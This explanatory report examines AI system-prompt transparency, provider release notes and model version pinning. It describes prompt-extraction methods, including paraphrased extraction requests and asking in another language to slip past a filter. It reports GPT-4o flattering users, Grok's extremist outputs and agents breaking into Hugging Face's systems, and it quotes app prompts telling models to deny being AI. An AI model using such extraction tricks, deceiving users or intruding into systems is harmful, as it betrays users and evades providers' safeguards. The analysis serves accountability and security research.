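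xAI's account is itself hard to check, since the text it blamed was never in the repository. The prompt may also have been only part of the cause. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt update alone, as a small change of wording doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. On his view, even a complete prompt history would have shown what set the behaviour off without explaining why the model was so easily set off.

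Within days the same repository was working well, and readers could see two edits that xAI made to Grok 4's prompt. When asked for its surname, the newly released model would search the web, find a viral meme about the episode and answer "MechaHitler". xAI posted an instruction telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added "even when asked" to the end of one sentence. The repository therefore showed a three-word edit in the same month that it left out a line xAI blamed for its worst incident of the year.

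### Manual copies and templates

Willison attributed the gap to xAI copying its prompts to GitHub by hand. That step is easy to forget, especially during an emergency, when the prompt may change several times in a day. An instruction added in the morning and removed by evening may never reach the public copy. A company can also withhold an edit because it is embarrassing, and outsiders would have trouble telling that apart from an oversight.

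Templates cause a subtler mismatch. A provider usually stores a prompt with blanks, called template variables, that software fills in when a chat begins. The Fable 5.1 prompt has a variable named currentDateTime near its end, which is replaced with the actual date in each user's chat. Willison notes that it is the only variable in the text and that placing it late makes sense for caching, which lets the provider reuse its processing of everything before the first difference between chats. Publishing this variable's name instead of a date does no harm, but a variable can stand for any text, including a whole paragraph that only some users receive.

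One of the files xAI edited in July 2025 ended in ".j2", the usual extension for Jinja, a template language that can include or drop passages depending on conditions. Such a file can produce different prompts. A reader can see every passage in it, but would also need the conditions and the values that filled the blanks to work out which prompt was used in a particular user's chat.

Willison proposed that xAI update its repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. The deployment step would also publish a timestamped copy, which would prevent forgotten or late updates and preserve instructions that lasted only a few hours. If this had been in place in July 2025, the repository's history should have shown the line that xAI blamed and when it was added and removed.

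Automatic publication would work only for prompts that go through the normal process. The employee who changed Grok's instructions in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review, and someone who can do that may also be able to bypass automatic publication. In a stricter design, the servers would load prompts only from the published store, so an unpublished edit could not take effect. Text about individual users, such as stored memories, would have to stay private, but the provider could still publish the template around it and the rules for filling it in.

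Automatic publication also doesn't stop a provider from leaving things out. Anthropic could post the prompt it uses when search is off within a second of every change and still withhold the other versions, the tool descriptions and the reminders. Outsiders would have to trust that the posted text is the one its servers use, unless it came with attestation, a cryptographic or hardware-backed statement of what text went into a computation. Anthropic could publish the other versions of the core prompt without any new technology, with a note on which chats use each one.

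## Should system prompts stay confidential?

Whether Anthropic should publish the rest of its prompt versions, and whether OpenAI should publish any of ChatGPT's, depends on what secrecy protects. Secrecy protects some rules for detecting abuse, and app developers have a reasonable claim to keep their own prompts private. The case for hiding the core prompt of a large consumer chatbot is much weaker.

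Developers often treat secrecy as the default. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) quotes Microsoft training material on OpenAI's models, which recommends that a chatbot decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports letting outsiders inspect prompts, but calls secrecy "partly legitimate" because it protects products against attack and guards proprietary design choices.

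### Would publication help attackers?

A published prompt gives an attacker the safety rules in plain language, including the exceptions. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5.1 bans song lyrics but exempts songs from before 1929, so a user who wants the lyrics of a recent song could try lying about its date. Someone who hadn't read the rule might have to try several other tricks first, and the provider could notice the failed attempts.

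The usual reply to the case for confidentiality is that attackers can get the prompt anyway. In an early study, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) gave known prompts to 11 models and tried to recover them. They wrote five requests, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence of the conversation, and had GPT-4 paraphrase these into 100 more. Another model then compared the answers and picked the one most likely to be genuine. A guess counted as a success if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. By that standard, they recovered 86% of the prompts given to GPT-4, for less than a dollar each, and between 68% and 95% of those given to the other models. With real services such as Bing Chat, they asked for the prompt in Japanese or another language because a filter looking for English text was less likely to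 catch it.

Those models are long obsolete, and the test was easier than an attack on a modern chatbot. One of the three sets of prompts contained nothing over 256 tokens, a small fraction of the length of a current Claude prompt. But extraction evidently still works, since Zheng and colleagues recovered a close match for Grok's prompt in January 2026. Many attackers don't need to extract prompts themselves, because collections of them are on GitHub. By July 2025, about 65,900 users had starred (bookmarked) the most popular collection that Neumann and colleagues drew on. Ordinary users can find the same files, but they can't easily tell which are accurate. So secrecy does little to stop a determined attacker and mostly deprives everyone else of a text they can trust.

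Security guidance also discourages relying on secrecy. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. A Japanese translation, OWASP's *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)*, explains that the real danger comes from storing sensitive data such as passwords in the prompt, or relying on it for tasks such as deciding who may see which records. Attackers can also work out many of the prompt's restrictions by using the app and watching how it responds.

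OWASP advises companies to design apps on the assumption that the prompt will leak, but it still counts a leak as a risk and does not tell companies to publish their prompts. It released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the category covering prompt leaks is now called "hidden context exposure" and includes any text kept from users that an attacker can read back. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* lists it eighth of ten.

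Another reply is that a safeguard is weak if it fails once people know about it. Cryptographers have worked on this basis since the 19th century, assuming that the enemy knows how a cipher works and keeping only the key secret. But a system prompt has no equivalent of a key. A model follows the prompt's rules most of the time, so they can prevent some harm even though they sometimes fail, and secrecy helps a little by making the failures harder to find.

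The case for confidentiality is strongest for rules meant to catch people who are hiding something. If a provider gives its model a list of phrases that suggest a child is posing as an adult, publishing the list would teach children what to avoid, just as a bank would help fraudsters by announcing which payments trigger an alert. Some of these rules are also easier to keep secret because they are criteria for a separate safety classifier, which are not in the chatbot's input and so can't be recovered by prompt extraction. But a provider could withhold only the sensitive passages, mark the gaps and publish the rest.

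Experiments could measure how much a published core prompt helps attackers. Zhang and colleagues measured whether prompts leak, but not what attackers achieve with them. A direct test would give two groups of attackers the same forbidden tasks, provide the prompt to only one group, and compare their success. Anthropic could run such a test on its own models.

### Trade secrets and other people's prompts

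Zhang and colleagues also make a strong commercial case for secrecy. Many AI products run on a model that any company can rent, so the prompt is most of what the developer has built, and someone who obtains it can largely reproduce the product. People buy and sell prompts on a marketplace called PromptBase. A finished prompt may also reflect months of testing that a competitor could skip by copying it.

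Some developers may also have a legal interest in keeping their prompts secret. In most legal systems, information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that posts its prompt online permanently gives up any trade secret claim to that text.

This argument is much stronger for a small app company than for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose main assets are their models. Much of Claude's prompt corrects the habits of one particular model, so it would be less useful to a rival with a different model. The large companies have also published prompts, including those of Codex and Grok Build, in a very competitive market. Anthropic keeps Claude Code closed, so it may see more commercial value in its coding prompts than in its chatbot's.

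Extraction weakens small companies' commercial case for confidentiality as well. Zhang and colleagues set up 60 test services and tried to identify which of six models each one used. They ran each service's recovered prompt on all six models and chose the one whose answers were most similar to the service's. They were right for 43 of the 60, compared with about ten expected from guessing. A competitor prepared to do this can often obtain both the prompt and the name of the model. Still, many competitors won't go to the trouble or take the legal risk, and publication would give the prompt to all of them.

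Providers also have a reason to keep their customers' system prompts confidential. A company that builds a tutoring app on Claude sends its system prompt to Anthropic with every request. If Anthropic published that prompt, it would be like a web host publishing its customers' source code. This doesn't prevent the tutoring company from publishing its own prompt, or Anthropic from publishing the ones it writes for Claude.

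Apps made by other companies also get the least outside scrutiny. Hobbyists compete to extract the prompts of famous chatbots but may never look at a little-known companion app. Some developers use this privacy to work against their customers. Lin and colleagues studied 88 products and found at least one instruction against users' interests in roughly 40% of them. One such instruction reads "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another forbids the model to reveal that it is drawing on the user's personal information. These instructions work only while the customer doesn't know about them, so a confidentiality rule that protects honest product work also protects them.

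### Misread prompts and relocated rules

A company might also fear that readers will mistake a prompt for a statement of its values. The longest passages may only correct a model's worst habits and reveal little about the company's priorities. A hostile reader could take Anthropic's deletion of its paragraph on emotional dependency as proof that it wanted users to become dependent. Words such as "fair" and "neutral" add to the risk of misreading because, as Neumann and colleagues point out, people disagree about what they mean. A company that expects every edit to make the news may start writing for journalists and produce vaguer instructions that work less well.

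Secrecy doesn't prevent any of this, since people read leaked prompts the same way, with less context and sometimes with errors in the text. Publishing reasons is a better remedy. Neumann and colleagues propose that companies record what changed, when, why and who authorized it, along with the expected effects and a plan for undoing the change. A company could give self-serving reasons, but outsiders could at least compare them with how the model behaves. Embarrassing readings are also sometimes correct. Grok was instructed to suppress sources critical of Musk and Trump, and anyone who drew conclusions about the author's values from that instruction would have been right to do so.

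The strongest argument for confidentiality is that publication may lead companies to move sensitive rules out of the prompt. A company that must publish only its core prompt can put an awkward rule in a tool description, a classifier or the model's training instead. Outsiders might have extracted the rule from a secret prompt, but they can't read it out of the model's weights. They could therefore learn less than they would have from leaks.

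A provider that publishes only its core prompt has an incentive to move rules it would rather not publicize into unpublished text. A possible example is Claude's procedure for ending abusive conversations, which Anthropic seems to have moved from the published prompt to an unpublished block. This doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding publicity, since engineers have good reason to keep a tool's rules next to its description. A provider could remove much of the incentive by also publishing its tool descriptions and a list of anything it withholds. It could still hide a rule in training, but the rule would then be slower to test and harder to reverse than a line of text.

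### What users say they want

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 adults through Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. All were fluent in English and had used a chatbot, and 44% used AI at least daily. They came from 19 countries, though more than half were from the UK or the US. Before answering questions about transparency, they read extracts from the published Claude and Grok prompts and divided points among the possible benefits and risks of system prompts. They were therefore better informed about prompts than most users, and perhaps more worried about them.

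Asked whether they wanted insight into system prompts, 67.9% of respondents said yes, 21.1% said it depended and 11% said no. Some of those who said it depended wanted insight when a chatbot gave legal, medical or financial advice, or when it refused an innocent request. More than half of those who answered a question about timing wanted information whenever the system changed, so a single page written at launch would not satisfy them.

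Lin and colleagues cite this survey for their statement that nearly 90% of users demand greater transparency. That figure is correct only if "it depends" counts as a yes, and "demand" is too strong a word for that answer. They also write that over 70% named trust as the central reason, but participants chose an average of about five reasons each from a list of ten, and 74.3% included trust among theirs.

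More than 90% of participants also accepted at least one of eight general arguments against transparency as valid. Security risk was the most widely accepted, at 72.5%, followed by misuse at 57%, and 40% agreed that people could use a prompt's value statements to accuse a chatbot of political bias. Participants had the least sympathy for companies' worries about brands and legal liability. But they never had to choose between openness and safety, so the survey doesn't measure how much risk they would accept in return for seeing a prompt.

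Neumann and colleagues let each participant choose a format for several moments. Of the 333 choices, 27% were for complete prompts and 23% for summaries, although the paper's summary describes these figures as shares of participants. Of the 53 people who wanted information in a settings menu, 47% chose the complete text. At the start of a new chat, summaries were more popular. People seem to want something short by default and the full text when they go looking for it.

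The survey's sample of 109 was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The survey also measured what people said they wanted, and many who asked for the full prompt might never open it. This is a weak objection to publishing, since a few diligent readers can alert everyone else.

### Partial disclosure

Summaries would be easy to read and reveal little to attackers or rivals. Neumann and colleagues imagine telling users in a short guide that the prompt makes the chatbot prioritise safety and accuracy. Almost any provider could write that about almost any prompt, and most edits to the prompt would leave the guide unchanged. It would not have shown the three words xAI added to Grok's instructions about its own identity. The researchers propose the guide as a first layer, with full details available in the settings, and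 it makes much more sense in that role than as a replacement for the prompt itself.

Publishing prompts after a delay is more useful to investigators. Anthropic revises its prompts heavily from one release to the next, so a rival that received each version 90 days late would often be copying outdated work. The delay would protect security less, because many safety rules stay in use for longer than 90 days. Delayed publication would also come too late to help users notice a change or get it reversed quickly, but it would help them trace the cause. Under a 90-day rule, xAI would have had to reveal the wording of the unauthorised edit of 14 May 2025 by mid-August, if it had kept a copy.

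A company could instead give its prompts only to a regulator. Officials routinely handle trade secrets, and they could compare a complaint with the exact text in use that day. Courts can also examine prompts after something has gone wrong. Lin and colleagues cite a Shanghai case in which two developers received prison sentences for rewriting a companion app's system prompts to make it produce prohibited content.

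If companies disclosed system prompts only to a regulator, the public would have to trust the regulator's competence and motives. A government could read a chatbot's instructions for discussing that government's policies, such as the export controls covered in the Opus 5 prompt, and press for changes without citizens seeing any of it.

Lin and colleagues prefer confidential review by independent auditors. Developers would submit their prompts before release, and auditors would check them for problems such as manipulation, conflicts of interest, unfairness and missing safeguards. A prompt that met the standard could earn a public certificate. If a prompt failed, its developer would receive a detailed report and advice on how to fix it. In the researchers' trial of the method, a language model picked out relevant sentences, trained annotators screened them, and three experts labelled an instruction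 as problematic only if they all agreed.

This proposal suits the two cases where secrecy is easiest to defend. An auditor could read detection rules without revealing them to the people the rules are meant to catch. App developers would submit their own prompts, so model providers would not have to disclose their customers' confidential prompts.

Certificates could go out of date quickly, which is a serious weakness. Excerpts reproduced by Neumann and colleagues show that xAI edited the prompt of Grok's reply bot on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. A certificate issued on 8 July would have been out of date the next day unless the auditor reviewed every edit. It would not have covered an unauthorised edit like the one in May either. The public would also learn very little. If a product had no certificate, users might not know whether it had failed or its developer had never applied. They also could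 not check the auditor's judgement, as they can with the researchers' trial, whose 88 prompts came from public collections of leaked and disclosed texts.

### Who decides what a reviewer can publish?

The value of confidential review depends on the reviewer's freedom to report bad news, which AI companies were negotiating in October 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed on "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to competitors.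 One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked.

Both companies disputed this account in part. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, but that it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

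Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-level system for outside evaluators that Anthropic set out on 15 October. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The third level adds access similar to an employee's. Six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have this access, and Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. The anonymous sources were therefore right that Anthropic wanted approval rights over at least some evaluators, but by mid-October it did not claim them over all evaluators.

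A firm hired only to audit system prompts would have a narrow task and perhaps no history with Anthropic, so it might well start at the lowest level. Anthropic could then block a report that one of its prompts misled users. Redaction would be a particular problem for prompt audits even at the higher levels, because the sentence that proves the auditor's point may be the text the company wants to keep secret. The auditor could publicly object to the redaction, but readers still would not know what the sentence said. METR's access also excludes customer data, which probably includes the prompts that app developers send to Anthropic, so auditors would need separate agreements with those developers to see them.

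What auditors publish can depend on more than their formal rights. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated how agents running on OpenAI's models came to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis and tone after receiving the company's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but acknowledged that their decisions about what to write and redact were influenced by not wanting to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Prompt auditors who relied on developers for access would face the same pressure, whereas people who read a published prompt can criticise it without anyone's permission.

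## How much do release notes tell users about a model update?

A published system prompt, even a complete one, doesn't show how a model has been retrained. When a provider changes a model's weights, users depend on what the provider chooses to write about the change. For ChatGPT, this is often an entry in OpenAI's Model Release Notes, a public log that starts in July 2024.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. In the release notes, OpenAI wrote that it had improved the timing of when the model saves memories and its problem-solving in science and maths. It also reported making "subtle changes to the way it responds", so that the model was "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

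In its account of 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes "didn't have enough information about the changes we'd made". It promised to communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, and to explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates, as it already did for major launches. Near the end of the same post, it weakened the first promise, saying it would try to communicate even subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. The first wording is the better one to hold OpenAI to, because OpenAI misjudged this update as subtle and could also misjudge whether the next one is meaningful.

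Willison was delighted with the post and concluded that users were "finally going to get release notes". The log was already more than nine months old, so he presumably didn't count entries like April's as release notes.

In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025), four former US government technologists complained that OpenAI had given only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not had them independently checked. They also asked how OpenAI had told users that the answers they received in those few days raised safety concerns. In the log, OpenAI wrote that it had reverted the update because of "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)", and linked to two blog posts. It did not suggest that users reconsider advice ChatGPT had given them that weekend.

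### Scoring 37 entries

The table below scores entries from four logs on six points. The OpenAI sample includes every entry from January 2025 to 18 August 2026 that records a change to a model or voice feature already in service. It excludes launches and retirements, and the 3 March 2026 entry, "GPT-5.3 Instant Update", is counted as a launch. The other companies' logs contain few such entries, so their samples are mostly launches of new models.

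An entry gets credit for describing a change in behaviour only if a user could check it by comparing old and new answers, so "fewer emojis" would count, unlike "more natural". It gets credit for giving a reason if the company says what prompted the change, beyond wanting a better model. Any mention of a test, monitoring or user feedback counts as evidence, even without a figure. A limitation counts only if it is a weakness in the version users are getting.

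| Sample | Entries | Date | Model named | Checkable change | Reason | Evidence | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI updates before the promise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI updates after the promise | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude apps, launches, August 2025 to October 2026 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini app, text models, September 2025 to July 2026 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
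| Grok API, launch of Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another reader might score a few of these entries differently. For example, OpenAI's entry of 3 October 2025 gets credit for giving a reason because OpenAI said it would stop sending distressed users to a slower reasoning model since GPT-5 Instant now handled them just as well. The entry gets no credit for evidence because OpenAI did not say how it had compared the two models.

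The last column is much less open to argument. OpenAI kept this half of its promise, to list known limitations, for one of the nine updates that followed, an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode on 7 June 2025. In that list, which is a good one, the company warned of small drops in audio quality, with odd variations in tone and pitch, and of rare "hallucinations" that sounded like advertisements, gibberish or background music. Three days later it included limitations in its launch entry for a new model, o3-pro. It then published six more updates over the next 14 months without a limitations section. On 28 May 2026 it told users that GPT-5.5 would lose canvas, a writing and coding workspace, but that was the withdrawal of a feature, not a weakness in the model's answers.

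The entries vary widely in how much they let users check. In November 2024, before the period in the table, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o mini and named the plans that would receive it, but did not say what had changed. In March 2026, it said it was reducing "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant and quoted examples such as "You'll never believe…", which users could search for in their own chats. Readers could also see OpenAI change its mind about emojis. It said in January 2025 that GPT-4o would use more of them, and in March that it would use slightly fewer. None of the 13 OpenAI entries includes a test score, though the January 2025 entry names several benchmarks on which GPT-4o had improved.

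Google's Gemini notes have a more promising design, since every entry has a "What" paragraph and a "Why" paragraph. But the template evidently doesn't help much, because Google can fill it with a slogan. For five of the eight models in the sample, the "Why" begins with the same sentence, "We want to make Gemini the most helpful AI assistant for everyone." The reasons given for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash are identical apart from the version number. In the most informative entry, for a September 2025 update to an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google told users to expect more headers, lists and tables.

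The notes for the Claude apps are mostly one or two sentences on each model. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6 that it had upgraded its smartest model and "improved its coding skills". Thirteen of the 15 launch entries refer readers to a blog post, so their low scores don't necessarily mean that Anthropic discloses little overall. The notes have no entry for retraining a model already in service. That may well be because Anthropic doesn't do this, at least in the API, where it promises not to change the weights behind a model ID. Under such a policy, a new model name in the menu gives users some notice that the weights have changed, and ChatGPT's users got no such notice in April 2025.

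xAI's developer notes read like a specification sheet. For Grok 4.5, xAI gave the price and the available levels of reasoning effort. Its entry for Grok 4.6 covered the length of input the model accepts, the types of input and the price, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a third-party tracker. Developers need that information, but none of it would help a user of the Grok app work out why its answers had changed.

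### Changes without an entry of their own

OpenAI's other promise, to communicate every update, is harder to test because the log doesn't show which updates were left out. However, two of the nine entries reveal earlier changes that seem to have gone unrecorded at the time.

On 6 June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini from ChatGPT because its monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed that version less than a week before, to improve the length of the model's answers. The log has no entry for the deployment, although OpenAI had promised about a month earlier to announce even subtle updates. Users of the log first learned of the change when OpenAI announced the withdrawal. The entry also leaves out whether answers had become longer or shorter, and what kind of content had set off the flags.

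The second case concerns how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time for the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake. OpenAI reported all three changes in a log entry dated 4 February, 25 days later, when it corrected the mistake. It could not have announced the accidental change before discovering it, but it knew about the other two from the start. During those weeks, people who chose Extended for accuracy got less reasoning than they had asked for. The entry is still one of the best in the sample, because OpenAI dated the changes, gave a reason and admitted its error, but it gave no figures for how large the reductions were.

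The log is incomplete for launches too. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, but the Model Release Notes have no entry for that launch or for those of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI promised warmer and more natural answers with GPT-5.1, a change in manner that users might want to look up. GPT-5.1 appears in the log only in March 2026, when OpenAI retired it. The entry for GPT-5 has no date.

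These launches were public, and the gaps arise partly because OpenAI keeps several logs. When it retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026 and moved existing chats to GPT-5.5, it left the change out of the model log and recorded it in a different set of release notes, captured in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* cover product features such as switching between accounts. OpenAI also has a combined log, available in Filipino as *Mga note ng pag-release*, with entries for mid-November 2026 on a payment wallet, email addresses and the end of two older voice modes. A user trying to date a change in ChatGPT's tone may have to search all of these logs.

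Companies also edit old entries. OpenAI's entry of 29 April 2025 links to an account it published on 2 May, so the company must have added to the entry at least three days after its stated date. In September 2026, Anthropic's release notes for Claude included a sentence in the 25 August entry about which plans had memory switched on by default. By November the sentence was gone, and the entry didn't mark the change. The edit may be trivial, but memory can alter a chatbot's answers, and an investigator would want to know its default setting on a particular day. As with prompt archives, copies saved by outsiders help to check the official record.

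### Why precise notes are hard to write

The same companies write very precise notes about software interfaces. xAI recorded that it had changed an image model's default quality setting from medium to auto, which currently means low quality for new images and medium for edits. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI told developers that it had changed how its API preserves the model's reasoning when they edit the beginning of a conversation, and linked to a guide for updating their programs. An engineer made each of these changes on purpose and could look up the old and new behaviour.

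Unlike a change to a published system prompt, a post-training update has no line of text that users can look up. Training adjusts weights that also affect the model's answers to questions nobody included in training, so a change meant to make the model more helpful with homework may also alter how it talks about a divorce. The engineers know which behavior they rewarded, but they can only find out how the model changed by testing it, and they can only test for things they think of.

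In an unusually frank release note in August 2024, OpenAI said that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the updated GPT-4o, but that it could not tell them exactly how the answers differed. It described working out how to measure and describe such changes as "an ongoing area of research in itself".

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually, but the company initially concluded that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A release note could have accurately described the tested effect of each change and still not told users about the sycophancy.

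Favourable test results can also mislead users, because a test may reward the same fault as the training. One of the changes rewarded the model for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Before release, OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares the results with those of the old one. OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings as one measure in such tests, so it probably judged the update partly on the ratings it had trained the model to increase. Because flattery is a fairly reliable way to increase those ratings, a release note saying that users liked the new version would have been true but quite misleading.

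It would be unreasonable to expect release notes to list every effect of an update, because a company can't predict them all. But the company does know what it was trying to change, what it tested and what it left untested, and it can state each of these separately. The phrase "subtle changes" tells users none of this.

### An entry for the April update

From what OpenAI says it knew before release, it could have published something like this on 24 April 2025:

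On 24–25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a retrained version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name. The new version was meant to choose better moments to save memories, solve science and maths problems more reliably, and take more initiative in conversation. Its training used fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness gave generally good results, and users in a small trial liked the new version. The trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used ChatGPT, but it did not check whether the answers they liked were good for them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with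 them too readily, and did not test this update for it.

A real entry should give the test figures, which OpenAI has never published. It should probably also have a line on the system prompt. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's account of the causes focuses on training and doesn't mention that message. Both accounts could be right, but there is no public description of the message to base the line on.

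OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models prohibited it, so singling out sycophancy from everything OpenAI had not tested is not just hindsight. A company can also list the unknowns without guessing what will go wrong, by going through its published rules and naming each one for which it has no release test. The first such list might be embarrassingly long, but that would be useful to know.

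OpenAI would have had a commercial reason not to publish this entry, since few companies want to launch a product by reporting that their own experts had doubts. But drafting it might have helped the company. OpenAI went ahead because the trial looked good, and later said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. If someone had been required to write the testers' doubts into a public note, directly under the statement that no test for sycophancy existed, they might have asked for a test.

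Users noticed the flattery quickly and without help from the release notes. The entry would have been most helpful after that, when it could have shown them that OpenAI had retrained the model that week, that user ratings had influenced the training, and that nobody had checked for flattery.

### Change logs for the Model Spec

Some of OpenAI's most detailed release notes concern the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". Four entries in the Model Release Notes between September 2025 and August 2026 describe revisions to it. In the first, OpenAI listed the new order of authority among instructions from different sources and explained which part had changed. OpenAI has placed the Spec in the public domain and publishes new versions on GitHub. It also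 warned that it would not write a blog post about every revision, so anyone following the changes needs to check the Spec's own site.

OpenAI revised the Spec heavily in autumn 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, compared the new text with the old. OpenAI's change log includes the line "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." This is more exact than almost anything in the company's notes on models, but a reader needs the earlier version to tell whether the rule became stronger or weaker. It used to be a root-level rule, which nobody can override in a conversation, and users can now override it explicitly. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he cites Claude Opus's opinion that it made no practical difference.

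Mowshowitz objected more strongly to OpenAI's description of another change as "deleting style guidance". The old Spec had whole sections telling OpenAI's models to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI cut back but did not entirely remove. Mowshowitz thought that loving humanity was not a matter of style. He could dispute the description because OpenAI had published both versions of the Spec. A user who doubts that a retrained model is "more measured and grounded", as OpenAI put it in February 2026, has nothing comparable to consult.

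Even a precise change log for the Spec records only what OpenAI wants its models to do, which can differ from what they do. GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, when the Spec already discouraged sycophancy. That rule hadn't changed, so someone who followed only the Spec would have had no hint of the new behaviour. The Spec and the models can also change at different times. OpenAI announced on 3 October 2025 that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, and revised the Spec's guidance on mental health on 27 October. The model's behaviour may have changed before the rule did. In other cases, a new rule may take months to affect a model, or may never affect it much.

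OpenAI could connect the two records fairly easily. It released a set of prompts for evaluating models against the Spec when it put the Spec in the public domain. Before each update, it could run the old and new versions of a model on those prompts and publish both scores in the release note. OpenAI might be tempted to train its models to do well on public prompts, so it would need to keep some prompts private and replace them from time to time. Users would then have at least a rough measurement of how the new version compares with the old one, which none of OpenAI's 13 update entries provides.

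## What does pinning a model version hold fixed?

Developers who use an API can take that kind of measurement themselves, as long as they can still call both the old and new versions. A pinned version stays available until the provider retires it, usually after a year or two. Telling which model names are pins is harder than it should be.

### Which names are fixed?

For a long time, developers could recognize a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, by the date in its name. OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot, while gpt-5 is an alias, a name the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. Anthropic used the same system up to Claude 4.5. In October 2025, it told developers that it typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, and recommended the dated names for apps in production.

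Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation. Since then, an undated name such as claude-opus-5 has referred to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic says people commonly misunderstand these names as following the latest version. The mistake is understandable, since claude-opus-4-5 has the same form and is an alias.

OpenAI has dropped the date from some names too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the documentation for a model from July 2026, snapshots let developers lock in a version so that its performance and behaviour stay consistent. The default snapshot is the undated gpt-5.6-sol, and the shorter gpt-5.6 is an alias for it. So gpt-5.6-sol is probably fixed, though OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, doesn't explicitly say that undated names are. Not every model in OpenAI's API is fixed. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both the API and ChatGPT without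 changing its name.

Google makes the weakest promise, saying only that stable models "usually don't change", though it advises developers to use a specific stable model, such as gemini-3.6-flash, for most production apps. It redirects names ending in "latest" with every new release, and gives two weeks' notice by email if the change could break existing software. In January 2026 it pointed gemini-flash-latest at a preview model, a type it can withdraw at two weeks' notice, and in May it moved the name to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google has also redirected other undated names, such as gemini-1.5-flash, an alias that it moved to a newer snapshot in November 2024.

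| Provider | Fixed name | Name that can move | Minimum notice of retirement | Calls after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | gpt-5 | 6 months for general models, 3 months for specialised ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | claude-opus-5 | claude-opus-4-5 | 60 days | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | gemini-3.6-flash, "usually" | gemini-flash-latest | 2 weeks for previews | Some fail, others go to a newer model |

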